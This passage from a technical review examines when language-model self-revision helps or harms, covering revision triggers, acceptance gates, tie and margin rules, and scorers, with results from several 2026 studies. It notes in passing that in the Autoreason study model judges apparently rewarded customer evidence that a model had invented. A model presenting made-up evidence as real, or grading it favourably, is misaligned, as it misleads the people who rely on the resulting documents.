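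The researchers calibrated the score on 968 answers generated without correction and evaluated it on a held-out half. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (roughly the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy) from 0.111 to 0.060. On answers that had both a trust score and the model's stated confidence, even the unscaled trust score was better calibrated, with an error of 0.093 against 0.139.

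Better calibration made no difference to the outcome. Harm did fall in a rerun of the physical constants with the gate and a corrected reference value, from seven cases to two, and from five to none for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. But the gate did not suppress any regenerations. Each answer contained only one claim, so its trust score was either 0 or 1. Every flagged answer scored 0, so the gate had no basis for blocking its regeneration.

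Correcting the reference value removed the harm to the two stronger models. The Sackur–Tetrode constant, used in the physics of gases, depends on a choice of standard pressure, and the reference had followed an older convention. This mismatch made correct answers look wrong, as a similar one did for band gaps. A comparison after regeneration would probably also have failed, because an answer that adopted the outdated value would have scored better than the correct original. The Platt gate's performance on answers with several claims is still unknown.

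### Predicting the benefit for each draft

The break-even condition from the previous section applies to a whole set of drafts. Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR), the method proposed in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, applies it to one draft at a time. It treats an answer to a financial question as a list of facts that it must state correctly. If m is the share of those facts that the draft misses, f the recovery rate and d the damage rate, the expected gain from repair is

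G(m) = m·f − (1 − m)·d

This is positive when m exceeds d / (f + d). The researchers estimate f and d by repairing every draft in a labelled calibration set. For a new draft, m is unknown, so CAR predicts it. A model answers five yes-or-no questions about possible errors, such as whether the draft omits something or attaches a number to the wrong year, and a regression combines those answers with features of the text.

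| Question set | Recovery rate f | Damage rate d | Repair if predicted m is at least | Drafts sent to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinRank | 14.2% | 9.5% | 40.1% | 62.7% |
| Fin-RATE | 11.5% | 8.9% | 43.6% | 55.4% |
| FinQA | 6.8% | 8.1% | 54.3% | 44.1% |

A draft that probably misses half its facts would be repaired on FinRank, where repair is expected to raise the share of facts it gets right by 2.4 percentage points. The same draft would be left unchanged on FinQA, where repair is expected to lower that share by 0.65 points. A rule that revised every draft that was probably flawed would revise this one in both cases.

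Overall, CAR recovered 14.6% of the missing facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. A plain request to verify and revise recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. Only part of the improvement comes from the trigger, since CAR also shows the model where to look and limits what it may change. The trigger raised the share of correct facts by 0.8 to 1.5 points compared with sending every draft through the same repair process. In tests of single components, letting the model rewrite freely did more damage than removing the trigger. On FinQA with a Mistral model, free rewriting lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, while repairing every draft lowered it by 2.4. Restricting the edit may therefore be a better first step than building a more sophisticated trigger.

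CAR's predictions of m are also fairly rough, correlating at 0.51 with the true values on development data. The rule gives the right decision on average only if these predictions are good enough, and it can't guarantee a gain on any particular draft.

### Training a trigger on the effect of revision

*Return or Revise?* trains a model to predict the effect of revision directly. The system has already drafted an answer and retrieved five passages, and it must decide whether to use them to revise the draft. For training, the researchers generated a revision for every question, graded both versions, and recorded whether revision had repaired the answer, harmed it or made no difference. The trained model uses the question, draft and passages to predict the chances of repair and harm, and the system revises when the chance of repair exceeds the chance of harm by more than a chosen threshold.

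In the main tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 questions with each of three retrieval methods. Always revising beat never revising by 6.3 to 10.4 points, and the learned policy added another 1.10 to 1.33 points. The policy allowed 94.0% to 96.0% of the helpful revisions, but also 38.0% to 46.4% of the harmful ones.

For one retrieval method, revision would have repaired about 2,411 answers and harmed about 789. On average, the policy prevented about 423 of the harms but missed about 96 of the repairs, for a net gain of 327 answers, or 1.26 points. A perfect policy would have gained 3.05 points.

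Predicting the effect of revision beat predicting whether the draft was right by only 0.23 to 0.68 points, and the difference was statistically significant for just one retrieval method. The retrieved passages mattered more. Hiding them from the policy, or swapping in passages from another question, cut its gain over always revising to about 0.2 points.

Some harmful revisions are hard to predict even when the model has the right passages. For a question about Henry VIII's second wife, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn, and the top passage confirmed it. But the model changed the answer to Anne of Cleves, who appears in the same passage. Nothing in the evidence called for that change, and it became visible only after the model had written the revision.

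The paper also tests replacing the revision with a fresh answer, which the model writes from the retrieved passages without seeing the draft. Choosing between the draft and the fresh answer was about two points more accurate than choosing between the draft and a revision. With OLMo 3 7B, the advantage was 4.0 to 4.6 points. For Llama, the fresh answers were less accurate than the revisions overall but more often right where the draft was wrong.

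### When a learned trigger is worse than a fixed policy

Zhang trained triggers using only features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format. The table compares these triggers with never revising and always revising.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
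| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

The trigger worked well for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where it kept useful revisions and avoided most of the damage. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the improvement came from revision itself. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the trigger gave up a gain of more than 27 points. In the last row, it prevented a collapse but still did slightly worse than leaving every draft unrevised.

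Zhang also tested a selector that chose one of these three policies for each combination of model and task. The chosen policy did worse than never revising in 10 of 82 combinations. These results are exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every trigger was trained and tested on separate items, but they suggest that builders should compare any trigger with both never revising and always revising. If they compare it only with the original drafts, they can mistake gains from revision itself for gains from the trigger.

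### The limit on perfect failure prediction

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied triggers for agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. After each action, a small critic model estimated the probability that the agent would fail. If this was above 0.6, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning.

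The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it would rank a random step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. Yet with the interventions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, fell from 64.0% to about 38% at best. Qwen-3-8B's rate fell by at least 2.3 points, and GLM-4.7's was unchanged at best.

Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 with Qwen-3-8B, and at every one the agent did worse than the 57% success rate it achieved alone. At the default threshold, it succeeded 51% of the time with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interventions. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on the way to a correct answer. A single reversal could make it abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search.

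The researchers then calculated how much a perfect critic could improve results if it intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. The gains on HotPotQA were 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Such a critic does no damage, so its gains are limited only by how often intervening rescues a failing run, which was about 18% of the time for Qwen-3-8B.

Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. (The paper's text gives a range of 11 to 17, which doesn't match its table.) This ceiling is higher than the one for predicting failure because a full second run was more likely to succeed than an agent interrupted halfway through, not because comparing finished versions is inherently better. With the same revisions, a perfect trigger and a perfect acceptance rule would reach the same accuracy, because both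 would keep every fix and prevent every breakage. Reaching the higher ceiling also requires two full runs of every task and a scorer that never picks the wrong one.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention, to check the break-even condition before deployment. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time in the pilot. Intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and disrupted about 56% of successful ones, so the failure rate had to be above 82% for intervention to raise the overall success rate. The pilot's failure rate met this condition, and the best gain in the full test of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. The pilot correctly indicated that intervention would help, but with only about five successes in every 50 tasks, its estimate of the disruption rate must have been very uncertain.

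### What each design can do that the other cannot

Only a trigger can avoid the computation needed to write a revision, and it saves computation overall only if running it takes less than the revisions it prevents. Zhang replayed the recorded runs and estimated that the learned triggers would save a median of 56.5% of revision tokens on BoolQ, 30.0% on GSM8K and 2.0% on Corr2Cause. These figures exclude the computation needed to run the trigger, which can be large. CAR, for example, examines every draft before deciding, and it used 56.4% more tokens than a single verification pass over everything.

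A trigger also prevents damage to any draft it doesn't send for revision, even if the scorer would have preferred the damaged version. This matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment, because comparing the results before and after can't reverse them. Verma and colleagues tested checks on an agent's proposed actions before it carried them out, in 400 scenarios with each of four models. The share of runs with an unsafe action fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, and to 7.1% when the agent could revise its plan. Task completion stayed at about 71%.

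A comparison happens after the revision is written, so it can catch a change such as Anne Boleyn to Anne of Cleves, which a trigger would have to predict. It also doesn't need a model of when revision helps, whereas CAR needed between 910 and 6,251 calibration questions for each question set. And because a comparison can discard bad revisions, the trigger in front of it can send more drafts for revision and miss fewer errors.

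The chemistry identity extends easily to a system with both. If the gate accepts a share α of the fixes and lets through a share β of the breakages, then

e1 = e0(1 − rd·rp·α) + (1 − e0)·φ·ρ·β

In the invented example with 100 wrong claims out of 10,000, the trigger alone led to 76 repairs and 99 breakages. A gate that accepted 90% of the repairs and let through 20% of the breakages would keep about 68 repairs and 20 breakages. Wrong claims would then fall from 100 to 52 instead of rising to 123.

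This calculation depends on β staying low for the drafts that the trigger selects, which may not happen if the trigger and the gate use the same scorer. A scorer that flags a correct claim as an error may also score the damaged version above the original, and the gate would then let through most of the breakages that the trigger had caused.

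## Writing the rule that accepts or rejects a revision

The comparison itself takes one line of code, but a builder also has to decide what to do with a tie, how large a gain to require, and what to deliver when the gate has rejected every revision. A basic gate works like this:

1. Score the draft and make it the incumbent.
2. If the trigger doesn't fire on the incumbent, go to step 6.
3. Ask the model to revise the incumbent.
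4. Score the revision with the same scorer and the same criteria.
5. If the acceptance rule favours the revision, make it the incumbent. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 2, unless the budget has run out or the gate has rejected several revisions in a row.
6. If the incumbent meets a minimum standard, deliver it. Otherwise use a fallback, such as passing it to a person.

Step 4 works only if the criteria stay the same between passes. In *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a checklist for each task and uses it in every pass, so the scores remain comparable. A builder who changes the criteria partway through has to rescore the incumbent.

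### Ties and margins

Ties are common when scores are coarse. In the LLMRefine experiments, Xu and colleagues subtracted 5 points for each major translation error and 1 for each minor one, so any two translations whose only error was major scored the same.

When the revision and the original score the same, the cautious choice is to keep the original. A tie gives no evidence that the revision is better, and the revision may have changed things that the scorer doesn't check. That risk matters most when the original drafts are usually right.

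But refusing ties can also keep the loop from reaching a better revision. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the model translated a Chinese complaint about a slow restaurant as "A meal had been waiting for an hour and a half." Under their strict rule, the loop was stuck on that sentence for five rounds. A looser rule let the wording change, and the fifth candidate was correct, "A meal took an hour and a half to arrive." The four candidates before it all scored −5, the same as the draft, so a rule that simply accepted ties could have accepted the same series of revisions.

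A builder can get some of both benefits by keeping two copies. When a revision ties with the earlier version, the next pass starts from the revision, but the earlier version remains the one to deliver until a later revision scores higher.

A margin requires the revision to outscore the original by a set amount. With a margin of 1 on a ten-point scale, a revision that raises the score from 6 to 6.5 fails. This prevents the gate from replacing a draft over a trivial or accidental difference, but it also rejects small, real improvements. Those improvements can't accumulate over several passes, because each pass starts again from the same draft. A sensible margin is roughly how much the score varies when the same text is scored repeatedly, and statistical tests can make this choice more rigorous.

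### Tolerating small drops without drifting

Some builders accept a revision that scores slightly lower because they think the difference is probably noise. The table shows the effect of a 0.5 tolerance when each version scores 0.4 lower than the last.

| Version | Score | Drop from the previous version | Drop from the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 8.0 | | |
| First revision | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
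| Second revision | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third revision | 6.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A gate that compares each revision with the version before it accepts all three and loses 1.2 points. A gate that compares each revision with the best score so far accepts the first revision and rejects the second. Over ten passes, the first gate could lose 5 points and the second no more than 0.5. Storing the draft that scored 8 and delivering it at the end would eliminate that remaining loss.

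Drift is harder to notice when the gate uses preferences instead of stored scores. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS, 2026) describes a loop in which a panel of model judges decides whether a new version replaces the incumbent. In one run, the loop continued for eleven passes after pass 15, where it would normally have stopped. Any new incumbent in those passes had won its vote, yet a fresh panel of seven judges preferred the pass 15 text to the pass 25 text by six votes to one. This is only one case, but it suggests that such a gate should sometimes compare a new version with the original draft as well as with the current incumbent.

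### What to do after a rejection

A working gate routinely rejects revisions. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the loop accepted 35 of its first 128 revisions. After a rejection, the gate can return the incumbent at once, try again from the same text, start a new draft, or ask a person.

Returning the incumbent immediately takes the least compute. Trying again helps only if the model produces something different, and often it doesn't. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) tested a loop that translates informal reasoning into a formal language, which a program called a proof assistant can check. On e-SNLI, a set of short everyday inferences with explanations, 99.1% of first revision steps produced a new candidate, but only 39.2% of second steps did, and the rest repeated earlier candidates.

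SHL0MS compared limits on consecutive rejections, using 17 recorded runs. Stopping after one rejection was too early, since a later version replaced the current one in 94% of runs. A limit of two stopped every run, after an average of 3.9 passes. A limit of three doubled the cost, and 24% of runs never reached it. A limit of two or three seems a reasonable starting point, though the right number depends on how varied the revisions are.

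Writing a new draft can help when the current one is a poor starting point for revision. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) tried to repair each of ten failed proofs of one theorem five times, with up to 32 rounds per attempt. Some proofs usually needed only a few rounds, while others were almost never repaired. The outcome depended more on the starting proof than on chance variation between attempts.

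The system therefore counts consecutive rejections and, at a set limit, asks two different models for new proofs. With at most 32 model calls per theorem, it proved 12.8 percentage points more theorems than the average of the two models working alone, and used 21.9% fewer calls. Those figures measure the whole system, including its second model and detailed error messages. The system can safely abandon its incumbent because it counts a proof as finished only when the proof assistant accepts it. A gate without such a check should keep the incumbent until a new draft scores higher.

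### Why the gate also needs a minimum

A comparison shows which version is better, but both may be too poor to deliver. The table gives the four cases for a quality bar of 7.

| | Revision reaches the bar | Revision falls below the bar |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than the draft** | Draft 6, revision 8: deliver the revision | Draft 4, revision 6: keep the revision, but retry or pass it to a person |
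| **Worse than the draft** | Draft 9, revision 7.5: deliver the draft | Draft 6, revision 5: keep the draft, but retry or pass it to a person |

In both right-hand examples, a gate with no minimum score would deliver a version that fails the standard. The lower right-hand cell also covers a draft that scores 8 and a revision that scores 5. That draft is good enough to deliver, so the gate should apply the minimum to whichever version it keeps, not to the latest revision.

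Published loops often lack a final step that rejects the best version if it still isn't good enough. LeVine and colleagues' system runs the best-scoring program it has found, however low the score. Xu, Quan and Freitas's system returns the version it has kept when its budget runs out, and on e-SNLI only 50.3% of those versions passed every check.

Requiring every check to pass would have held back the other half, including some correct work. In 24% of the e-SNLI problems that human annotators examined, at least one check rejected a correct first draft. The minimum therefore needs its own test on labelled cases, and probably shouldn't include checks that often reject correct work.

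### Strict improvement of a combined score

The simplest acceptance rule reduces quality to one number and accepts only a higher one. Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, apply it to mathematical theorems and their proofs, which several models translate into the formal language Lean. Their score is

score = V × (L + M + Q) / 3

V is 1 if the proof assistant accepts the translation and 0 if it doesn't. L, M and Q are model judges' ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well the translation preserves the logic, how accurately it represents the mathematical objects, and how clear and concise it is. Multiplying by V prevents an elegant but invalid proof from replacing a valid one. The acceptance rule uses 0.001 in place of 0 so that it can still rank two invalid versions. In each round, the highest-scoring candidate replaces the current version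 only if it scores strictly higher.

Zhang, Valentino and Freitas call the resulting progress "certified". Their proof subtracts an allowance for judging error from the score to get a lower bound on true quality. The allowance is the same for all valid translations, so a higher score always gives a higher lower bound, but true quality can still fall.

After six rounds, the process reached an average score of 90.27% on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, and 52.45% on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Most of that success came from combining several specialised models. With GPT-5.4 alone, the scores were 55.64% and 20.19%.

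The fairest comparison for the rule is GPT-5.4 revising freely for six rounds, with the researchers then picking its best-scoring version. That version scored 51.88% and 19.54%, which is 3.8 and 0.7 points below the gated process. But the gated process also generated fresh candidates and made more generation calls, so the rule may account for only part of the difference. The scores of two smaller models that revised without the rule rose and fell with no clear improvement.

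The same model judges chose the versions and graded them. Scores from judges in another model family also rose almost steadily, and one human expert's ratings supported the trend.

### How a rising total can hide a new failure

If the scorer checks the rental contract summary against five items and combines the results into one score, a gain on one item can offset a loss on another.

| Item | Draft | Revision |
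|---|---|---|
| States the rent | pass | pass |
| States the deposit | fail | pass |
| States the notice period | pass | fail |
| Explains who pays for repairs | fail | pass |
| Uses plain language | pass | pass |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** |

A rule based on the total score accepts the revision, and the tenant no longer learns how much notice to give. Counting the notice period as three points would prevent this, since the draft would lead 5 to 4. But if the list had two more minor items and the revision fixed both, the revision would win 6 to 5. Weighting alone protects an essential item only if its weight is at least as large as the combined weight of everything else a revision could gain.

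The score used by Zhang, Valentino and Freitas allows no loss of validity, but it lets a gain in one of the other three qualities offset a loss in another. On ProofNet, some of those three qualities levelled off or fluctuated after the third round while the total kept rising.

An item-by-item rule compares the two columns row by row. It accepts a revision only if at least one item that failed before now passes and no item that passed before now fails. Here it would reject the revision despite the two repairs. The loop could then try again with an instruction to keep the notice period, and might get a version with all five items.

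A softer rule allows each item a small loss. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution* uses one when it decides whether to replace its scorer. The new scorer must do strictly better than the old one on one set of cases, and on a second set its accuracy must not fall by more than 0.10 for any type of error. In one such decision, the new scorer correctly judged 19 pairs of answers that the old one got wrong, and misjudged two that the old one got right. This allowance needs a fixed reference point for the same reason that the tolerance for small drops does.

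### Ordered criteria with no new failing item

Xu, Quan and Freitas combine an item-by-item comparison with an order of priority. Their loop accepts a revision in any of these cases:

1. The revision passes every check.
2. The proof assistant now accepts the translation when it didn't before, or still rejects it but reports fewer kinds of error.
3. The result from the proof assistant hasn't changed, at least one item that the model judges had failed no longer fails, and no new item fails.

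Case 3 needs some care because model judges are inconsistent. A judge may miss a fault in the incumbent and then flag the same fault in the revision, which makes an old problem look new. The system therefore judges the incumbent again. If the judge flags the fault this time, the rule doesn't count it against the revision. This avoids some false rejections, but it also favours the revision because the judge has a second chance to find faults in the incumbent.

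On ProofNet, the proof assistant accepted 91.4% of the loop's final translations, and 75.6% were valid and faithful to the original according to a separate model judge. Reflexion, an ungated method in which a model reflects on feedback and tries again, reached 86.3% and 72.0%. The difference comes from the feedback as well as the acceptance rule.

Human annotations show more directly what the gate let through. On the two Lean datasets, ProofNet and miniF2F, the loop fixed 8% and 16% of the annotated problems and broke none. On e-SNLI it fixed 16% and broke 8%, raising the share of correct translations from 44% to 52%. Even with a gate, then, the loop had a recovery rate of 29% and a harm rate of 18% on e-SNLI, as defined earlier. These rates are rough, because the published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests samples of only about 25 problems.

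Xu, Quan and Freitas also used the separate model judge to trace 13 cases in which a translation lost its meaning during revision. Case 2 accepted three of these revisions because the formal result had improved, although the judges had flagged a new failure in two of them. In the other ten cases, the judges reported no new failure. Weak judging therefore explains most of the harmful acceptances, and the order of priority only a few.

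The judges' warnings should probably carry some weight even when the formal result improves. The simplest way is to apply the "no new failing item" condition to case 2 as well, but that works only if the judges rarely raise false alarms. Compared with human annotations, the judge that checked for missing claims wrongly failed 0.3% of items on ProofNet and 47.5% on e-SNLI. On e-SNLI, letting that judge veto revisions would block a large share of good ones. An item should be able to veto a revision only if its error rate is low on the relevant kind of task.

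Fewer false alarms would also reduce breakages in another way. The loop stops as soon as a version passes every check, so it can damage a correct draft only if a check wrongly rejects it.

### A vote that includes the unchanged version

A strategy document or a workplace policy may have no obvious checklist to score against, so *Autoreason* replaces the score with a vote. In each pass, one model call criticises the current version, another revises it in response, and a third combines the revision with the current version. Three judges then rank the unchanged current version, the revision and the combined version under random labels, without seeing the criticism or any earlier discussion. First place earns 3 points, second 2 and third 1, and the current version wins ties.

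Because of that tie rule, a challenger can replace the incumbent only if at least two of the three judges prefer the challenger. If two judges prefer the incumbent, each gives it a lead of at least one point, and the third can give the challenger a lead of at most two. The worst result for the incumbent is then a tie, which it wins.

SHL0MS compared *Autoreason* with four ungated prompting methods for revision on five business-writing tasks. After repeated passes, a panel of seven model judges gave *Autoreason* an average of 27.8 points out of 35, compared with 22.4 for the best alternative, a loop of criticism and revision. *Autoreason* came first on three of the five tasks. After one pass, it came third with 22.2 points, behind a prompt that asked for a harsh critique and rewrite, which scored 29.0. This fits the idea that a gate mainly prevents damage from accumulating, but *Autoreason*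 also used about six model calls per pass, while the alternatives used about one.

Model judges both run the gate and grade the result, so the writing scores measure what models prefer, a limit SHL0MS acknowledges. One strategy document began with no customer evidence. Its final version included details of customer validation that a model had written and nobody had checked against real data, so the judges may have rewarded invented evidence.

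Programming problems allow a more independent test, because hidden test cases determine whether a program is correct. On 150 contest problems, *Autoreason* raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 73% to 77%. With the weaker Haiku 3.5, it reached 40%, compared with 31% for choosing the best of six attempts at the same cost. With Haiku 4.5, it gained four points on the tests available to the loop but nothing on the hidden ones, where every strategy reached 60%.

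### Returning the best-scoring attempt

A loop can also accept every revision while it runs and choose among the versions at the end. *RubricRefine* does this for programs that call outside tools, when the agent may run its program only once. A model scores each attempt from 1 to 10 against the task's checklist. The loop stops at a score of 10, after two rounds in a row without a new best score, or after five rounds, and returns the highest-scoring attempt.

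The returned program never scores lower than the first attempt, which is the same assurance a gate gives. Unlike a gate, the loop revises the latest attempt each round, even if it is worse than an earlier one. If the first three attempts score 6, 4 and 5, the loop returns the 6, but it made the third attempt by revising the 4, where a gate would have gone back to the 6.

The scoring also protects critical items to some extent. If one fails, the total can't exceed 7, which keeps the program below one that passes every critical item. The cap doesn't help when a revision fixes one critical failure and introduces another, because it then applies to both versions.

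Averaged over seven models, *RubricRefine* succeeded on 86% of tasks in M3ToolEval, a test of programs that combine several tools, compared with 62% for a single attempt and 64% for Self-Refine. These figures give little evidence about the rule of choosing the best attempt. About 90% of tasks reached a score of 10 within two rounds, and for those the last attempt was also the best, so the rule could have changed the result only on the remaining tenth. The checklist mattered more, since the same loop succeeded on 78% of tasks when it used one fixed checklist for all of them.

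The method also depends on accurate tool documentation. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the documented parameter names with wrong ones, GPT-4o succeeded on 60.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 42.1% with *RubricRefine*. The checklists had copied the wrong names, and the loop rewrote correct calls to match them.

### What a strict gate costs

A gate that accepts only improvements can't pass through a worse version on the way to a better one. In the LLMRefine experiments of 2023, Xu and colleagues measured this cost by comparing the strict rule with accepting everything and with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse version, especially early on. It always accepts a revision that scores at least as well as the current text. Otherwise, the probability of acceptance is

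exp((new score − old score) / (n × T))

Here n is a scaling constant set to 4, and T is a "temperature" that starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. On the scale where a major error counts for 5 points, a revision that adds one has about a 21% chance of being accepted in the first round and 7% in the sixth.

The table gives results after five rounds for outputs in which the feedback model had found an error. Automatic measures scored the outputs against reference texts, and higher scores are better.

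| Rule | Chinese–English 2022 | Chinese–English 2023 | English–German 2022 | English–German 2023 | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 67.6 | 67.3 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Accept everything | 69.9 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 25.4 | 27.4 |
| Accept only improvements | 69.6 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 70.1 | 69.2 | 81.0 | 78.4 | 26.4 | 28.3 |

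The strict rule beat accepting everything on three of the six sets, lost on two and tied on one. Simulated annealing beat the strict rule on all six, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. On long answers, the strict rule gained 7.4 points and annealing gained 8.1, but on the 2023 German set the strict rule gained only 0.3 points and annealing gained 1.4. Professional annotators who compared German translations preferred the annealed version 31% of the time and the strict version 22%, and had no preference 47% of the time.

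Some of this loss may come from rejecting ties, as in the restaurant example. A builder could avoid that part by accepting ties while still rejecting lower scores. The experiments used PaLM 2, a much older model, so the loss may be larger or smaller with current models.

Xu and colleagues' version of simulated annealing returns the last text it accepted, which can score lower than the original draft. Storing the best-scoring version separately, as *RubricRefine* does, and returning that version instead would let the loop explore worse revisions without delivering one.

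## Choosing what does the scoring

Every acceptance rule in the previous section needs a scorer that can distinguish revisions that improve the original from those that make it worse. How well a scorer does this depends on what information it has and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the reviser, the model that writes the revision.

A scorer's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it shares the reviser's mistakes. Suppose a gate judges 1,000 revisions, of which 30 are breakages, and the scorer misjudges 50, making it 95% accurate. If its mistakes are independent of the reviser's, it misjudges about 5% of the breakages and lets one or two through. But if both models misread the same problems, 20 of the scorer's 50 mistakes might fall on breakages, and the gate would let 20 of the 30 through.

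| Scorer | What it can catch | When it is likely to share the reviser's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or a database | Faults that someone wrote a rule for, or values that someone stored | Rarely, though it has gaps and errors of its own |
| Software tests | Failures on the cases that the tests run | When the reviser also wrote the tests |
| A different model | Potentially any fault in the text | When both models learned the same misconception |
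| The same model | Potentially any fault in the text | Often, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge |

### Fixed rules in GuardedRepair

Xia's GuardedRepair, which repairs maths solutions, does all its scoring with fixed rules. A first model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solves each GSM8K problem. The rules then recompute the solution's equations, look for numbers in the problem that the solution doesn't use, and compare how the problem and the solution use each quantity. If a problem has three bags of four candies and the solution counts only four candies, the rules flag a missing multiplication. This comparison relies on the words near each number, so it is much cruder than actually reading the problem.

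The trigger fires if the solution is empty, contains an arithmetic error or a contradiction, or shows one of several high-risk mismatches. It also fires if an overall consistency score falls below 0.65, or below 0.90 when the solution seems to omit a condition. The 508 GSM8K problems it selected included 43 of the 58 that the first model got wrong.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then has up to three attempts at a repair. The first prompt passes on the rules' diagnosis as a hint. The second asks for brief arithmetic in a strict format, and tells the model to keep the original answer if it is defensible. The third asks for a solution from the original problem and treats the draft only as a warning. After each attempt, the system checks that:

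1. The final answer differs from the draft's.
2. The candidate has exactly one readable final answer and doesn't discuss the prompt or the earlier solution.
3. The rules find no high-risk mismatch between the candidate and the problem.
4. An explicit calculation leads to the final answer. "276/12 = 23" counts, but "Time saved = 64" doesn't, since the model may have copied the number from the problem.

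The system accepts the first candidate that passes and keeps the draft if none does. The exact conditions vary with the kind of fault in the draft.

The table compares GuardedRepair with simpler uses of the same stronger model on GSM8K.

| Procedure | Calls to the stronger model | Accuracy | Fixes | Breakages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every draft | 0 | 95.60% | 0 | 0 |
| Solve every problem again and accept every answer | 1,319 | 93.03% | 13 | 47 |
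| Solve the 508 triggered problems again and accept every answer | 508 | 96.06% | 13 | 7 |
| GuardedRepair, one attempt | 508 | 96.06% | 6 | 0 |
| GuardedRepair, up to two attempts | 1,007 | 96.13% | 9 | 2 |
| Up to three attempts with guards, but without the draft or hint | 1,498 | 96.29% | 12 | 3 |
| GuardedRepair, up to three attempts, without the calculation check | 1,487 | 96.59% | 15 | 2 |
| GuardedRepair, up to three attempts | 1,498 | 96.89% | 17 | 0 |

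With one attempt per triggered problem, GuardedRepair and unguarded solving reached the same accuracy. GuardedRepair broke no correct answers, while unguarded solving broke seven, but GuardedRepair also fixed seven fewer wrong answers. Further attempts recovered many of those fixes.

The guards still rejected good repairs for eight of the 25 wrong drafts that received a correct candidate. In one of the eight, about a daily calorie deficit, the draft's answer was 31 and the candidate correctly gave 105,000/200 = 525. The system rejected it because the rules still flagged a possible mix-up between quantities. In another problem, a similar leftover warning blocked a candidate that would have changed a correct 803 to 760.42. Xia checked 50 such warnings by hand, most of them about mixed-up quantities, and judged only six to be clear risks and the other 44 harmless.

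The rules don't cover some errors. In a problem about juggling, a candidate counted two balls as still available after the crowd had caught them, and answered 6 instead of 4. The answer was consistent with the equations and the rules detected no mismatch, so the system accepted it. This did no harm because the draft was also wrong, but a candidate with the same kind of error could replace a correct draft.

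### Breakages in the reruns

Xia ran the GSM8K repair stage three more times on the same drafts. Those runs fixed 19, 13 and 12 answers and broke zero, one and two, respectively. On ASDiv, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, the drafts came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much weaker model. GuardedRepair raised accuracy on the main sample of 1,000 problems from 78.4% to 87.6%, with 92 fixes and no breakages. Three other samples had 87, 91 and 104 fixes, with two, four and six breakages, respectively. SVAMP and MultiArith, two other problem sets, had one breakage each. So the zeros in the main runs were partly luck, and finding no breakages in a sample of this size would not rule out a small harm rate anyway.

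The reruns also make it harder to say which guard matters. Two breakages occurred when the calculation check was removed, but one rerun of the complete system had two as well. The version limited to two attempts had two breakages that the main run, which allowed three, did not. The third attempt can't explain this difference, because the system takes the first candidate that passes and would have accepted the same bad candidates before reaching a third attempt. The model must have produced different candidates in the two runs.

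For the same reason, it is unclear whether showing the model the draft and the hint helps. The worst rerun, with 12 fixes and two breakages, had almost the same result as the run without the draft and hint. The evidence for the trigger and guards together is better, since all four GSM8K runs beat both the original drafts and the unguarded alternatives.

### Why the stronger model scored lower

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 93.03% of the problems, which is odd because the weaker model had solved 95.60%. The output limits might explain the gap. In repair calls, the model had to return structured data with at most four short steps, within 768 tokens. If the output was malformed, it had one retry with a limit of 512 tokens. Xia doesn't give separate settings for the run on all the problems, so it isn't clear whether the same limits applied.

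The counts suggest a mechanical cause. When the stronger model solved only the triggered problems, it broke seven of 465 correct drafts, or 1.5%. If it gave the same answers to those problems in the full run, the other 40 breakages came from the 796 correct drafts in which the rules had found nothing suspicious, a harm rate of 5.0%. Those problems were easier for the first model, which got only 1.8% of them wrong, compared with 8.5% of the triggered problems. The mathematics is unlikely to make a stronger model fail more often on easier problems, so cut-off working, unreadable answers or some difference between the two runs seems a more likely cause.

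The 47 breakages are therefore weak evidence that a stronger model does harm by solving problems from scratch, but better evidence that a builder shouldn't accept new answers just because they come from a stronger model, since a formatting problem can do as much damage as bad reasoning.

### Scoring an output by running it

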